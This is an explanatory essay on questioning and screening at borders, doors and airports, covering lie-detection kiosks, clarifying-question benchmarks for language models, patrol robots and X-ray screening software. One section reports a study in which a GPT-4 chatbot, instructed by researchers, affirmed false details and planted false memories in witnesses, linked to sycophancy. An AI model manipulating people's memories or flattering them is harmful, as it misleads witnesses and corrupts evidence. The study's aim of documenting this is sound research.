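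The network's accuracy depended greatly on whether it had seen the person before. When it had trained on other seconds of the same people's interviews, it classified more than 96% of the film correctly. The researchers then held back one liar and one truth-teller, trained the network on the other 30 people and tested it on those two. Over nine such runs, its accuracy averaged 74% for liars and 76% for truth-tellers. Scores for the liar varied widely, from 100% in five of the runs to 10% in another.

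The two groups also differed by sex, with seven women among the liars but only three among the truth-tellers. A guess based only on sex, that every woman lied and every man told the truth, would have been right for 19 of the 32 participants, or 59%. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, call the results initial and expect a larger sample to improve them.

Even if the 75% held up, it would be far too low for a border. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, 10 of whom are threats, software with these rates would flag about 7 of the threats and some 24,000 harmless people, and someone would have to question all of them.

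The Intercept (2019) reported that people who asked for iBorderCtrl's documents received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out. Riccardo Coluccini of the Hermes Center, a digital rights group, called the technology pseudoscientific. iBorderCtrl remained a research project, and its EU funding ended in 2019.

### Why a script cannot follow up an odd answer

The kiosk at Nogales could recognise only "yes", "no" and "repeat", but applicants kept giving other answers. When one person replied "That's a good question", the software took it for a yes or a no. People also tried to explain their answers, which the kiosk could not process. Women who had changed their surnames on marriage did not know what to say when asked about other names. A Mexican applicant stopped to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country. A woman realised that she had answered an earlier question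 wrongly and found no way to go back.

Any officer could have sorted these out in a sentence. A script can do so only if its author foresaw the answer and wrote the next line for it. AVATAR's script did branch, so if an applicant said yes to having used other names, it could ask whether they had used them illegally. An author can write both branches for a yes-or-no question, but "What is in your case?" has more possible answers than anyone could write branches for. Unusual answers most need a follow-up, and an author is least likely to foresee them.

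Elkins and colleagues wanted AVATAR to ask the same questions in the same order and tone every time, because a tired or irritable interviewer changes how people respond, and sensors might mistake the effect for deceit. Fixed questions make the measurements easier to compare, but they rule out the method that worked for the airport agents, who based each test on what the passenger had just told them. Better voice recognition alone would not have solved this problem, because the kiosk needed to keep the conversation constant in order to measure the person.

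### People who could overrule a lie detector

AVATAR's developers meant to leave the follow-up to an officer, who would combine the machine's flags with his own judgement. Psychologists have tested whether people improve on an automated lie detector in this way.

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) explain why they expected people to help software detect deception. If a traveller says he will take the Tube into London from Stansted Airport, a person may know that the Tube does not go there, but software that counts kinds of words would miss the mistake.

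Researchers collected 1,640 written statements about what people planned to do in the next week. Some people described their real plans, and others pretended that somebody else's plan was theirs. The researchers trained software on 80% of the statements and had it classify the rest. They then showed 325 of the remaining statements to 586 people, who judged how likely each was to be a lie and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. One group worked without the software. A second group saw the software's score and could move it anywhere on a scale of 0 to 100, and a third could move it by no more than 10 points.

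| Who judged | Liars caught | Truth-tellers cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People free to overrule the software | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People who could move the score by 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

The overrides did not help. People who were free to overrule the software judged 25% of the liars and 24% of the truth-tellers to be lying, so their judgements lost almost all the information the software had provided. The 10-point limit prevented most of this loss, but people in that group mainly cleared more liars and truth-tellers alike, much as a higher threshold would have done. People also did not help where the software was unsure. On the 180 statements closest to its dividing line, the software was right 62% of the time, and people free to overrule it were right 55% of the time. The journal version,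 *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), reaches the same conclusion.

Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the result to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest. This assumption is sensible in ordinary life, where most people are honest, but half the statements in such an experiment are lies. The judges also had little chance to use the kind of knowledge in the Stansted example, because each statement described a stranger's private plans. They had no training in what to look for and, most importantly, could not ask the writer anything.

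More accurate software does not seem to solve the problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. They set the verdicts to be right either 89% or 54% of the time and told participants which. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth. The better detector scored 0.90 on its own, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54 and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance.

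People adjusted the detector's score most when it was most confident that someone was lying. This is partly because a score at the very end of the scale can move in only one direction. But their corrections did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident that someone was honest, so people were probably also reluctant to accuse. This pattern is the opposite of automation bias, but it may not hold for a guard who asks for the machine's opinion. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically.

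A detector that is right 89% of the time on everyday stories would be remarkable. Loconte and colleagues say that real detectors are 60% to 90% accurate and often do badly on material unlike their training data. An officer may be right to distrust such a system. But one of their earlier results is directly relevant to the airport interviews. Software working from transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions identified liars and truth-tellers with up to 77% accuracy, compared with 59% for experts and 55% for lay people. The person who asks a good question may therefore not be the best judge of the answer.

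### A puzzle with one fact missing

Unlike a script, a language model can respond to an answer that nobody foresaw. Researchers have mostly tested this ability through clarifying questions. People ask a clarifying question before answering or acting, to get a missing fact or find out which meaning the other person intends.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a language model can identify a missing fact, in a form that a computer can mark. Each problem has some quantities, rules that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. The problems are underspecified, meaning that the target cannot be worked out from what is known. Learning one more value is always enough to solve the problem, and the model has to choose from a list the question that would supply it.

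Here is their simplest example. Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If *x* is the number she started with, *e* the number she ate and *y* the number left, the rule is *y* = *x* − *e*, and the problem gives *e* = 1. The model can choose among three options:

- No question is needed.
- How many eggs did Janet have at the start?
- How many eggs did she eat?

Only the question about how many she started with is right. The number she ate is already in the problem, but nobody can work out *y* without the starting number. If she started with six, she has five left.

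The man at the side door fits the same pattern. Suppose the rule is that a cleaner whose pass has failed may come in if his company confirms that he is on shift. The guard already knows that the pass has failed, so he learns nothing by asking the man to try it again. He would learn something new by asking where the man lives, but the answer is irrelevant under the rule. He needs to find out whether the company confirms that the man is on shift.

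In harder QuestBench problems, the useful question is one of many possible questions, most of them useless. If a problem has *n* quantities and learning any one of *s* of them would solve it, someone guessing at random without repeats needs (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1) tries on average to find one. For Janet's eggs, this is 4/2, or two tries. For the planning problems, in which a robot has to stack blocks without knowing exactly where they all are, the average is 18.5.

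The models that Li and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly in more than 80% of the school mathematics problems but in less than half of the logic and planning ones. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. A more lasting finding is that models often failed to find the missing fact in problems they could solve once they had it, which suggests that solving a problem and seeing what it lacks are partly separate skills. On the planning problems, the models also tended to commit to an answer even when "not sure" was an option.

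### When models ask, guess or stay silent

QuestBench gives the model a list of questions to choose from. In real work the model has no such list and must first recognise that it should ask at all. Newer experiments suggest that models now fall short at this step.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks that lacked some information. Each model ran 100 sessions and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The ideal rate may be below 100%, because a worker can sometimes do the job correctly despite a gap in the instructions. But a model that never asks can only guess whether a gap is harmless or serious.

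The timing was poor too. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through. A late question may mean redoing some work in an office, but at the side door the police could already be on their way when the system asks the cleaner whom he works for. All three companies have since released newer models, which may ask more often or sooner.

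In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, although they did well on complete questions. Sometimes a model recognised that information was missing but kept reasoning and gave a definite answer anyway. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, made models better at noticing missing information and at declining to answer, but they still noticed it more often than they declined. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes a similar failure with ambiguous requests, which models recognise as ambiguous but rarely ask about.

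These models can notice a reason to ask a question and still not ask it. The weakness seems to lie more in habit than in understanding, which is fairly good news, since training and instructions can change habits. A doorbell's owner can tell it to ask every visitor why he has come. A good follow-up question is harder to guarantee, because the model has to notice by itself that the visitor's answer doesn't make sense, and then say so instead of politely carrying on.

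### A chatbot that planted false memories

A question can change what the other person remembers, so asking more questions is not always better. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a chatbot that played a police interviewer.

Researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery, then divided them at random into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. Another filled in a written survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these asked about a security camera outside the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that only read them out in order. The fourth got them from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a 2023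 language model, and also commented on each answer.

Chan and colleagues instructed this last chatbot to back up the false details. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot told him he was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised his attention to detail. Another participant was unsure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one.

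All participants answered a further set of questions soon after the interview, and nearly all did so again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details they accepted as true.

| Group | Soon after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only read out questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

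The 36.4% comes from an average of 1.82 false details out of five, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of the participants. Soon after the interview, the group with the commenting chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as the group with no interview. A week later the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the people without an interview made more mistakes than before. Those who had talked to the commenting chatbot were still more confident in their false memories.

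The experiment shows what a badly instructed interviewer can do. The questions were bad even without the language model, and the written survey alone doubled the number of false details. The model added commentary, which raised the figure from 26.8% to 36.4%. There was no human interviewer for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a person following the same instructions would have done less harm. People do make this kind of mistake. The airport agent who suggested "import and export" to the Chinese student also supplied an answer and then accepted it.

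It is also unclear how often a chatbot would do this without instructions. Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An interviewer with that tendency would confirm whatever it heard, which would make it dangerous with witnesses and of little use against liars. An obvious safeguard is to have the model ask "How did the robbers arrive?" without saying whether the answer is right. The experiment did not test this, so it is unknown how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

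### When the answer may be false, frightened or in another language

When a model asks for the missing fact in a text puzzle, such as how many eggs Janet started with, it can rely on the answer, but a stranger questioned by a guard may give a false one.

The best question is different when the person answering may lie. In a puzzle, the guard at the side door should ask the man whether he works there, because that is the missing fact. But a real burglar would say yes as readily as a cleaner, so she does better to ask whom she can ring, and to use a number already on file rather than one he gives her. A model that is excellent at spotting missing facts might still ask the worse question unless it also considers how a liar would answer.

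Language models know a little about almost every job and city, so one could probably think of a question about school chemistry that a real teacher would find easy. Software already helped the airport agents vary their questions. But an impostor could also spend the week before his flight rehearsing with a chatbot that plays the interviewer, until he expected most of the questions.

Researchers could find out who would gain more by repeating the airport trial with a language model alongside the trained agents. QuestBench and the office tasks are no substitute, because nobody in them has a reason to deceive the model.

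Machines have their clearest advantage over a lone officer in language. The kiosk that interviewed the border guards in 2012 offered five languages. At Nogales, the first version worked only in English, and many applicants could not use it. Once the researchers added Spanish, 47% of applicants chose it. But a kiosk also has to interpret how people answer. During the English-only test, a woman stood beside her husband and quietly helped him with the questions, and the software recorded his answers as slow, which the theory behind such kiosks treats as a possible sign of lying. In the second test, Nunamaker and colleagues found no significant difference in risk scores between interviews in English and in Spanish, which is somewhat reassuring. A language model that reads only the words would ignore such delays, but it could mistake a clumsy translation for an inconsistent story.

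Fear may be the hardest of the three, because a frightened person may give complete and consistent answers that hide what matters. Suppose a man has just hit a woman and is still in the room. She rings a police non-emergency line and complains of loud music next door, the only excuse she could think of for calling. She gives the address, the time and her name, each in a word or two. Treated as a puzzle, her request has nothing missing, and a model could fill in the whole form and end the call. The right question is whether she can talk freely, worded so that she can answer yes or no while he listens. To ask it, the person or machine taking the call must suspect, before she hangs up, that the complaint is not the reason for the call.

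## Patrol robots, and people who do not question them

Machines have difficulty helping a caller who has to hide her reason for ringing, but they should easily be able to help someone who sees a fight and presses an emergency button. In 2019, a patrol robot in a California park failed in this easier case, mostly because of decisions people had made before the fight began.

### What a patrol robot does

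The robot was a Knightscope K5. It is egg-shaped, weighs about 400 pounds (180 kg), carries four cameras and moves at up to 3 miles an hour, but cannot climb stairs, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. It follows a pre-programmed route and plays recorded messages. A button on its body lets people talk to someone in another location.

How a customer sets up a K5 determines what it reports. The police in Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, planned to have it detect faces, number plates and smartphones and alert the department when one matched a blacklist, according to police records in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. New York's police later used the same model without facial recognition or video analytics. Its sensors only kept it from bumping into things, except for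 a heat sensor that alerted officers to dangerously high temperatures, according to NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the department's published policy.

Huntington Park's police told the city council that the K5's sensors let it "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal". This overstated what a blacklist can do. A match can show that a car belongs to somebody the police already know about, but not that two strangers are about to fight. MuckRock also found nothing in the records to explain how a person would get onto the list.

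### The emergency button in Huntington Park

Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in the car park of Salt Lake Park and repeatedly pressed the emergency button on a patrol robot marked "POLICE". The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Someone rang 911 instead, and fifteen minutes later a woman who had been in the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* relays this account from NBC News.

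The button sent calls to Knightscope instead of the police, and the police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC that this would continue until his department had worked out how to handle them, according to Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help*. The robot had been patrolling since June. Its cameras filmed around the clock, but the police could not watch the live video. Neither Gizmodo nor Futurism reports whether anyone at Knightscope answered Guebara.

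The message Guebara heard makes sense if the robot's sensors registered her as an obstacle. But better sensors would hardly have helped, because she had already noticed the fight and was trying to report it. She needed someone at the other end to ask what was happening and whether anyone was hurt, and then to send officers. The city had labelled the robot as police before deciding who in the police would answer calls from it. Another visitor, Violete Alvaraz, asked NBC, "Should I still call 911?" The police should have answered that question before the robot's first patrol.

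By February 2020 the button did reach police dispatchers, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The company also published the police department's comparison of the park with and without the robot.

| Police activity in the park, June to December | 2018, no robot | 2019, with robot |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 |
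| Arrests | 11 | 14 |
| Citations | 120 | 38 |

The police concluded that the robot was having a positive impact. The fall in crime reports is probably too large to be due to chance, but the city had brought in the robot after residents complained about safety, and a park that has just had a bad year will often improve without any help. The drop in citations from 120 to 38 may only mean that officers, who issue them, visited less. The department describes the robot as working "at full capacity" throughout these months, but for some of them its emergency calls went to Knightscope, and any calls that stopped there may be missing from the 2019 figures. A comparison with a similar park that had no robot would have helped, but the department did not give one. According to Knightscope, the city council voted five to none in August 2021 to renew the contract for two years.

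### The same robot in the New York subway

New York began a trial of a K5 at the Times Square subway station in September 2023. Mayor Eric Adams said that it would patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, and that its button would connect riders to a live person at any hour. In principle, this solved the problem Guebara had met. A police officer would accompany the robot during the trial, mainly to answer the public's questions about it, and it would then go on "solo patrol". These plans come from the transcript of the launch, New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement* (2023).

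Officers accompanied the robot throughout the trial, and stairs kept it from leaving the station's mezzanine, according to WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024). A security officer told the *New York Times* that the police would "never let it do anything" and that he rarely saw it away from its charger, Popular Science reports. The robot had reportedly been in storage since early December. The trial formally ended in February 2024, and the police then retired the robot, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

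Adams had praised the robot for costing $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage, and said that the city would pay only while it was operating. The trial reportedly cost $12,250. If the robot worked every scheduled hour from its launch until early December, it patrolled for about 420 hours and cost roughly $29 an hour, not counting the pay of the officer next to it. The trial also could not show what the robot would have done by itself, because an officer was always there to notice trouble and speak to people.

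### Patrol robots in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, 404 Media and its partner Proof News had found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Some were trials with a fixed end, and reporters are more likely to hear about a robot in a public park than one in a private warehouse, so these figures don't quite give a failure rate.

The more recent robots in that investigation mostly recorded things and gave warnings:

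- In Dublin, Ohio, a K5 patrolled a downtown park for less than ten months before the city cancelled a two-year pilot in May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests, though there may have been little crime to find.
- In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another company, Daxbot, spent three months in a car park. They recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the parking rules and shared the data with police.
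- In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and his video of it became popular online. He visited often, and noticed after a while that the robots no longer shouted at him. They stopped, faced him and moved on slowly.

In Salem, a police sergeant said complaints about the car park were "drastically down" since the robots left, but did not know whether to credit traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. In Huntington Park, crime reports fell after a robot arrived. Simple before-and-after comparisons like these settle little, because if a fall counts in a robot's favour both after it arrives and after it leaves, it is hard to see what result would count against it.

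An earlier trial at San Antonio's airport in 2024 came closer to checking whether people belonged there, because the robot had to scan badges. A spokeswoman said it struggled with scanning, communication and navigation, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. After a month, the airport turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease.

404 Media does not describe any of these robots asking a stranger why he was there. Technology alone no longer explains this, since a doorbell can ask that question and a language model can follow up on the answer. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, doubts that conversation would be enough. She told 404 Media that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations guards face daily and performs "miserably" outside its training data. But she was speaking generally, and the recent trials hardly tested her view because the robots rarely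 had to interpret anything a person said.

Knightscope now plans to sell robots and human guards together. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told 404 Media that neither technology nor people can do everything.

### A robot at a locked door

In 2016 Serena Booth, then a Harvard student, and her colleagues tested how people behave when they control access to a building. They placed a small wheeled robot beside the locked entrances of two student dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. "Piggybacking" means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent.

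The students had reason to be careful. Signs at every entrance told them not to let others in, and an email less than a week earlier had warned them about thieves who got in this way. The robot carried a camera. A hidden operator controlled it and chose its lines, which a speech synthesiser read out. It began with "Hello! Would you let me in?" and added "Please!" if the person walked on. It could answer questions only with phrases such as "Yes", "No" and "My name is Gaia". It was too slow to slip through behind anyone, so it could enter only if someone held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users.

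The 108 participants met the robot in 72 encounters, 47 with one person and 25 with a group. In some encounters the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and told people it was making a delivery. In others it started inside and asked to be let out.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To come in, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
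| To come in, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| To go out, with no disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The disguise made the biggest difference to people who were alone. Many who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for, whereas nearly everyone who met the disguised one believed it was delivering cookies. People took the logo and box as an explanation for its presence and did not ask, which is the same effect a burglar relies on when dressed as a courier.

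Groups were much more willing than individuals to let the plain robot in. This may be partly because a group has more people who might hold the door. But most of the groups were pairs, and if two people each had an independent 19% chance of helping, at least one would help only about 34% of the time. Booth and colleagues suggest that people kept their doubts to themselves when they were with others. Some groups also laughed and talked about how cool the robot was. The samples were small, so the exact rates could easily change if the study were repeated.

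The low rate for individuals is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them did not question the robot either and typically walked past it. One person backed away and used another door about 20 metres away, which kept the robot out but left it there for the next resident. Of the participants who believed a person was controlling the robot, 61% spoke to it, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous. People may see little point in questioning a machine, although some participants may have decided there was an operator only after the robot replied.

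Only one of the 108 participants, a member of a group, asked about permission to enter: "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that opens the door. The robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in. The question was good and came in time, but it made no difference because nobody treated the missing answer as a reason to refuse. *Automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that Booth was troubled that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised. For the robot with cookies, a better question would have been who had ordered them. Even a genuine delivery robot might have no card, but a resident could come down and confirm the order.

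In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. In 13 of those, the same person or group helped it through the door. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, and Booth and colleagues say participants did not seem to be joking. The researchers suggest people may have assumed that someone else, such as the dormitory's guards, would deal with any danger.

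The way the interviews were done makes the result a little less alarming. Afterwards the researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question invites people to list worries, and some may have thought of a bomb only when they heard it. Booth and colleagues counted any mention of a bomb, whether during the encounter or in the interview, so nobody knows how many people suspected one while they were holding the door. The difference in questions may also help explain why people who mentioned a bomb had helped more often than the rest (87% against 51%), though that gap could be due to chance.

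### What students cannot show about guards

This test involved residents on their way home, not guards. Holding a door is ordinary politeness, and a student who lets in a stranger risks very little. A guard usually has instructions about whom to admit, someone to ring when unsure, and a job to lose. The robot was also a novelty, and one student let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. A guard who saw delivery robots every day might be less curious about them, but might also stop checking them, much as in automation bias.

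Both dormitories had security guards, and one participant ran to fetch one when the robot spoke. The guard let them both in, but he already knew about the experiment, so the encounter doesn't show how a guard would have reacted to an unfamiliar robot.

Evidence about other trained staff is discouraging. Booth and colleagues cite an official American report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, or 95%. The agents were people, not robots, and airport security became stricter after 2001. The employees also had other work to do, so a guard posted at the door might have stopped more of the agents.

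## X-ray bag screening by people and by software

A bag screener has only one job while at the X-ray screen, unlike the airport employees who let undercover agents follow them through doors. She looks at a picture of each bag and decides within seconds whether it might contain a gun, a knife or a bomb. If so, a colleague searches the bag. Airports and researchers plant test items and count how many she finds. Software can examine the same pictures, so people and machines are easier to compare here than in most security work.

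### Planted threats and two kinds of error

Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray images of real bags. The screener presses a key when she spots it, and the machine immediately shows whether she was right. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that studies airport screening, explains that European Union airports must review these results periodically. Screeners who find too few of the added threats, or stop too many other bags, have to retrain.

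Bag screening can produce two kinds of error, missed threats and false alarms. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) compares two simulated explosives detectors that balance these errors differently. One flags 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, while the other flags 60% and 5%. Among 1,000 bags, 10 of them with explosives, the first would flag about 9 of the 10 and 198 harmless bags. The second would flag 6 of the 10 and about 50 harmless bags.

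The first detector looks more capable, but it is only less strict. Researchers measure how well a detector separates threats from harmless bags with an index called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of threats flagged, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *d′* is 1.08 − (−0.84) for the first detector and 0.25 − (−1.64) for the second, or about 1.9 for both. An airport that switched from the first to the second would have fewer false alarms but miss more threats, with no gain in accuracy.

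### Why people miss what they rarely see

People change their own threshold without meaning to. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists and TSA officers. At real checkpoints, well under 1% of bags contain threats, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

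Part of the explanation is that searchers become reluctant to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall, and people decide more quickly that nothing is there. This is partly reasonable, since a doubtful shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. It would be sensible if both errors were equally harmful, but a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search. Eye tracking shows that people also look at fewer objects in each image, so they can miss a target they never looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* adds that people's attention drifts more often when targets are rare.

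The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. Threat image projection works on a similar principle, but even with it, prohibited items appear in only about 2–4% of images.

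Tiredness may affect screeners less than one would expect. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. In a study with Oslo Airport, CASRA had one group of screeners work for an hour without a break. The share of prohibited items they caught did not drop, although they felt more stressed than colleagues who had breaks. But they knew it was a test, and an earlier study at working checkpoints found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high.

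### The American covert tests of 2015

Citing officials briefed on the results, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News in June 2015 that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Government officials then confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

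The tests behind this 95% covered the whole checkpoint, so they cannot show how often someone looked at an X-ray image and missed a weapon in it. *Individual differences* is among the papers that have since cited the figure as a miss rate for baggage screeners. John Roth, the department's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee later that year that covert tests at eight airports had found failures by people, in the technology and in TSA's procedures, according to 50SkyShades' *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*. The testers were also trying to beat the system, so ordinary smugglers might be caught more often.

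Official scores can also be too high. In another TSA programme of covert tests, GAO found that screeners did much better when TSA's own officers at local airports ran the tests than when outside contractors ran them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* argues that such tests should be independent and unannounced. A high pass rate from an agency that tests itself is therefore weak evidence. The 67 failures are also weak evidence about screening today, because they are more than a decade old and airports have since bought new scanners.

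### Two ways to use an alarm

According to CASRA, explosives detection software looks for suspicious material, while software for guns and knives looks for their shapes. An airport can use an explosives alarm in two ways. With an automated decision, the software sends every flagged bag to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. With on-screen resolution, the software draws a red frame around the suspicious area and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search, which keeps a human in the loop, as many people want for AI.

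*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with unaided screening in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well without software, and it helped them only with explosives that were harder to recognise. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both.

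In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport screeners a simulated screening task with on-screen alarms from one of three detectors. Two were the detectors compared above. The third was the standard detector switched on for only a quarter of the bags, as an airport might do if it chose bags by risk.

| Simulated detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were correct | Alarms the screeners accepted |
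|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Stricter | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Standard, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, but a screener who accepts 28% of alarms when 30% are correct is accurate only if she accepts the right ones. With the standard detector, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on the explosives that were hardest to recognise. Of 100 such explosives, the software would flag 86 and the screeners would clear about 43 of those, so the two together would detect fewer than the software alone. Huegli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore true ones.

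The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs with every detector, including the one that flagged only 21% of them. They cleared most of the false alarms, so they stopped a similar number of harmless bags whether the software flagged 5% or 20% of them. This keeps the queue moving, which is why some countries chose on-screen resolution.

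The screeners made much better use of the software than people in the lie-detection experiments did, probably because they could recognise most bombs without it. Their judgement failed when they could not tell whether the alarm was right, which was also when they most needed the software.

The problem could well be worse at a real checkpoint. The rates in the table imply that roughly 9% of the test images contained explosives. At a working checkpoint the share is about 1–2%, counting planted images and covert tests, so only 4–8% of the standard detector's alarms would be correct. Newer scanners use computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the bag, and may flag fewer than 5% of harmless bags. But even if a detector caught 80% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, only about 14–25% of its alarms would be correct. If fewer than half of alarms are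 correct, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search. Computer simulations suggest that checkpoints could search 5% of bags without extra staff.

A later experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), found both the cry-wolf effect and the opposite error. Screeners given a harder task ignored many of the alarms and also missed most of the explosives that the software had not flagged. The paper attributes these misses to over-reliance on the software. The same screeners can therefore trust the software too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it doesn't, so telling them to trust it more or less would fix only one of these errors.

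### A frame around the wrong object

An alarm can also distract a screener from something else in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed results from 99. The simulated software looked only for explosives. It flagged 75% of the bombs and wrongly flagged 7% of the other images. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, while another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife, where the alarm's red frame marked something else.

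Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when the frames were misplaced on half of the knife images. If the misplaced frames caused the whole drop, detection on those images fell by about 16 points. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. It is hard to be sure, because a third group did about as badly with misplaced frames on only a quarter of the knife images. The researchers also left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, so the real range of performance was wider than the results show.

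The bomb results reflect better on the screeners. Software and screeners together found 90–93% of bombs, but the software flagged only 75%, so the screeners must have found at least 60% of those it missed. Huegli and colleagues still recommend searching every flagged bag, whatever the screener decides, but they also want screeners to keep checking the images so they can pick out other bags to search.

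### Bags that no person looks at

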